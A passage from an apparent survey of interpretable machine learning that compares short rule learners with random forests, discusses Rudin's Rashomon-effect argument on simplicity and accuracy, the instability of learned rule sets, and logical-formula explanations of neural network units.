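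On 12 data sets, the algorithm produced an average of seven rules, each with at most four conditions. The rules had an average accuracy of 85 percent and covered 97 percent of cases. A random forest was also about 85 percent accurate, and it never beat the rules by more than 3 points on any data set. The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. With seven rules and an overlap limit of 40 percent, the guaranteed coverage is at best about 47 percent of the highest possible coverage.

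Two other rule learners, IDS and RIPPER, were right 82 and 80 percent of the time, although their rules covered only 35 and 31 percent of cases. Antony and colleagues call this the "high accuracy-low coverage problem". Cases that match no rule get a default label, which can be right very often. In the version of the bank data that Soegeng and colleagues used, 88 percent of cases have the same label. In a slightly smaller version, the new algorithm and the random forest both reached 90 percent, so we can learn little from their tie. A conditional regression avoids this problem because it has no default.

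**Choosing all the terms at once.** Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use a general-purpose solver to search for the best DNF with a fixed maximum number of terms. On their artificial data sets, this maximum was 20. For m examples and n attributes, the solver minimises

$$\text{training errors}+0.06\sqrt{\frac mn}\times\text{literals}.$$

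With 8,100 examples and 100 attributes, the penalty for adding a literal equals the penalty for 0.54 errors. The solver will therefore add a literal to correct a single training case, so the penalty only weakly favors short rules.

The method averaged 99.0 percent accuracy on nine standard data sets, against 97.5 percent for the next best method, and no competitor beat it on any of them. In one set, the task is to tell whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. A rule with eight terms of three literals, one term for each winning line, describes a win exactly. The method's solver was right every time, RIPPER 97.9 percent of the time, and CART, a classic decision tree method, 93.2 percent. Greedy searches like those in RIPPER and CART can therefore lose accuracy even when a perfect short rule exists.

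On Adult, a larger data set with more than 48,000 cases, the solver reached 76.07 percent accuracy after 15 minutes, exactly what always predicting the most common label would achieve. Starting from RIPPER's rules and removing 70 percent of the unused connections raised the accuracy to 85.5 percent after two hours. Pammer and colleagues don't report how long the learned rules are, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy each extra term or literal adds.

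| Method | Data sets | Measure of size | Limit on terms | Limit on literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soegeng and colleagues | 28 | total literals | indirect, through the number of nodes | number of attributes per node |
| Antony and colleagues | 12 | number of rules and longest rule | at most 12 rules | at most 5 per rule |
| Pammer and colleagues | 10 real, 20 artificial | literals in use | fixed maximum | a penalty for each literal |

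### Is there usually a short rule among the good ones?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". In a 2015 paper on healthcare that Dziugaite and colleagues quote, Caruana and colleagues similarly wrote that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility".

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers with another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

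Noise is why there are so many good models. When outcomes are partly random, a complicated model fits some of the randomness and does badly on new data. Analysts then have to use simpler models, and a larger share of these are about equally good. If the good models include a complicated function and everything within a certain distance of it, then any simple function within that distance is also a good model.

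The hospital's attributes allow about 2 × 10^10 conditions with three terms. If one in a million of these were nearly as accurate as the best model of any kind, there would be about 20,000 to choose from, but there may be none. Rudin's argument depends on simple functions coming close enough to complicated ones, and a large number of good complicated models doesn't guarantee that. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a conflict between accuracy and interpretability as the case where no interpretable model is among the accurate ones.

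Rudin makes the claim for noisy data in tables, and says that images and language are different. If a picture contains a chair, the right label is always "chair", so there is no randomness for a complicated model to overfit. Dziugaite and colleagues give a related reason why readable models may be less accurate on such data. When some allowed model fits almost perfectly, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples, a class of models with a capacity of 100 then has an estimation error of about 1 percent. A readable class with a capacity of only 25 that can't fit perfectly has an estimation error of about 5 percent, so it both fits worse and has a larger estimation error.

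The results for TT-Sparse mostly fit Rudin's distinction. On Jungle, a dataset of board game endgames where the position determines the winner, TabM is almost perfect and the rules are far behind. On COMPAS, where nobody can predict rearrests well, nine literals do as well as TabM. But tic-tac-toe also has no noise, and a short rule predicts it perfectly. Short rules seem to fall behind when the pattern is complicated as well as free of noise.

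But small data sets are weak evidence for Rudin's view. In the regression example, the model with two features was more accurate with 40 patients only because 20 coefficients were too hard to estimate. Something similar may explain why short rules do so well on the heart and diabetes data. The Alzheimer's data that Antony and colleagues used, with more than 100,000 records, are more convincing. A random forest was right for 74 percent of cases in one task and 87 percent in the other, and sets of 9 and 11 short rules matched it. But the trees in the forest had at most seven levels, so a stronger model might have been more accurate than the rules.

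A better test would draw small and then larger samples from a large, noisy data set, and at each size compare the accuracy of the best short rule an exact solver can find with that of the best complex model. If the two remain equally accurate as the samples grow, Rudin is right about that kind of data. If the complex model becomes more accurate, the two matched on small samples only because there was too little data to fit the complex model well.

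How much lost accuracy is acceptable depends on the use. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which random forests beat the best readable model by less than 5 percentage points of accuracy on average, and by less than 0.1 in AUC. The paper calls this a limited penalty, but in a screening test, losing several points of accuracy could mean missing many patients.

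The dispute is also partly about what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card, such as a well-optimised decision tree or a sum of curves, one for each feature. Breiman seems to have had in mind linear models and trees from CART, which builds a tree step by step without optimising the whole. Rudin considers a straight line too simple for many uses. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A conditional regression could still use a straight line if its condition covered only the ages where the risk falls steadily, but it would make no prediction for anyone older.

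### Good rules that change with the sample

If many rules are about equally good, small differences in the data can decide which one the computer returns. In *MOSS*, Liu and Mazumder (2025) split the Galaxy data set into training and test data in five different ways, and each time learned nine rules with RuleFit, which chooses rules only for their accuracy. The rules predicted well, with an average R² of 0.85, but none appeared in all five sets of rules.

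An auditor who had checked the first nine rules would have to start again after each new split. The auditor might also have drawn conclusions that the next set of rules wouldn't support, such as that a certain threshold matters.

Stability selection deals with this problem by learning rules from many resampled versions of the data and keeping those that appear most often. With SIRUS, a method of this kind, two of the nine rules appeared in all five splits, but R² fell to 0.74. MOSS chooses the rules that minimise prediction error, subject to a limit on their number and a minimum for how often they appear in the resampled data. On Galaxy, four rules appeared in all five splits and R² was 0.83, so most of the accuracy lost with SIRUS was avoidable.

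Liu and Mazumder measure the similarity of two rule sets A and B by

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no rule in common. Two sets of nine rules that share three score 6/18, or one third. The measure counts only exact matches, so "over 60 and a smoker" and "over 61 and a smoker" are as different as any two rules, even though they cover almost the same patients. Some of the instability may therefore matter less to a reader than the scores suggest.

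The features in a regression can change in the same way. Suppose the outcome depends on this year's smoking, with a correlation of 0.3, and this year's smoking has a correlation of 0.95 with last year's. If the regression can use only one of them and is fitted to 120 patients, it will select last year's smoking in about three samples out of ten. The predictions hardly change, but a doctor would draw a different conclusion about what matters.

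According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), equally accurate models may also give different predictions for the same person, often enough to make decisions look arbitrary.

One response is to show people many good models instead of one. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) sets out the task of listing and counting every rule set with a good enough combined score for error and size. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) do something similar for small decision trees, with an algorithm that regularly finds almost all of the near-optimal trees using far less time and memory than an exact search. A doctor could then look for a model that avoids an expensive test or an implausible term. For conditional regression, the version of find-and-eliminate that returns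 every acceptable rule would provide such a list. The list could contain thousands of rules, too many to read, so the doctor would need a way to filter them.

### Formulas for the units of a neural network

The length of a formula also limits how well it can describe part of a neural network. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes in photographs. For each unit, they marked the parts of images where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They then looked for a formula that picked out the same parts by combining labels such as "water", "river" and "blue" with "and", "or" and "not".

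Each formula's score is the area that both it and the unit picked out, divided by the area that at least one of them picked out. A perfect match scores 1. The average score rose from 0.059 with a single label to 0.099 with up to ten labels, and longer formulas added little.

For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with a score of about 0.05. A formula with three labels scored 0.12, and one with ten labels scored 0.17. The ten-label formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and it still left most of the unit's behaviour unexplained. A reader who saw only the single label would think that the unit detects bullrings, when it responds to sports fields in general.

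Mu and Andreas also tested a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores were still rising when formulas had more than 30 labels, but short formulas still helped find faults. One unit responded mainly when the second sentence contained a word such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and pushed the network towards "contradiction" whatever the first sentence was about. In this network, the units that formulas described best tended to be active when the network made mistakes (a correlation of −0.60 between score and accuracy). In the image network, the correlation was +0.31. A unit that closely matches a short formula may therefore have learned either a sensible concept or a crude shortcut.

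*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) matches formulas to several ranges of a unit's activation, not just the highest values. Mu and Andreas built formulas one label at a time and kept only the ten best at each step, which can miss the best formula of a given length. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces that search with an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula within its rules for building formulas, so a low score for a three-label formula can no longer be due to the search missing a better one.
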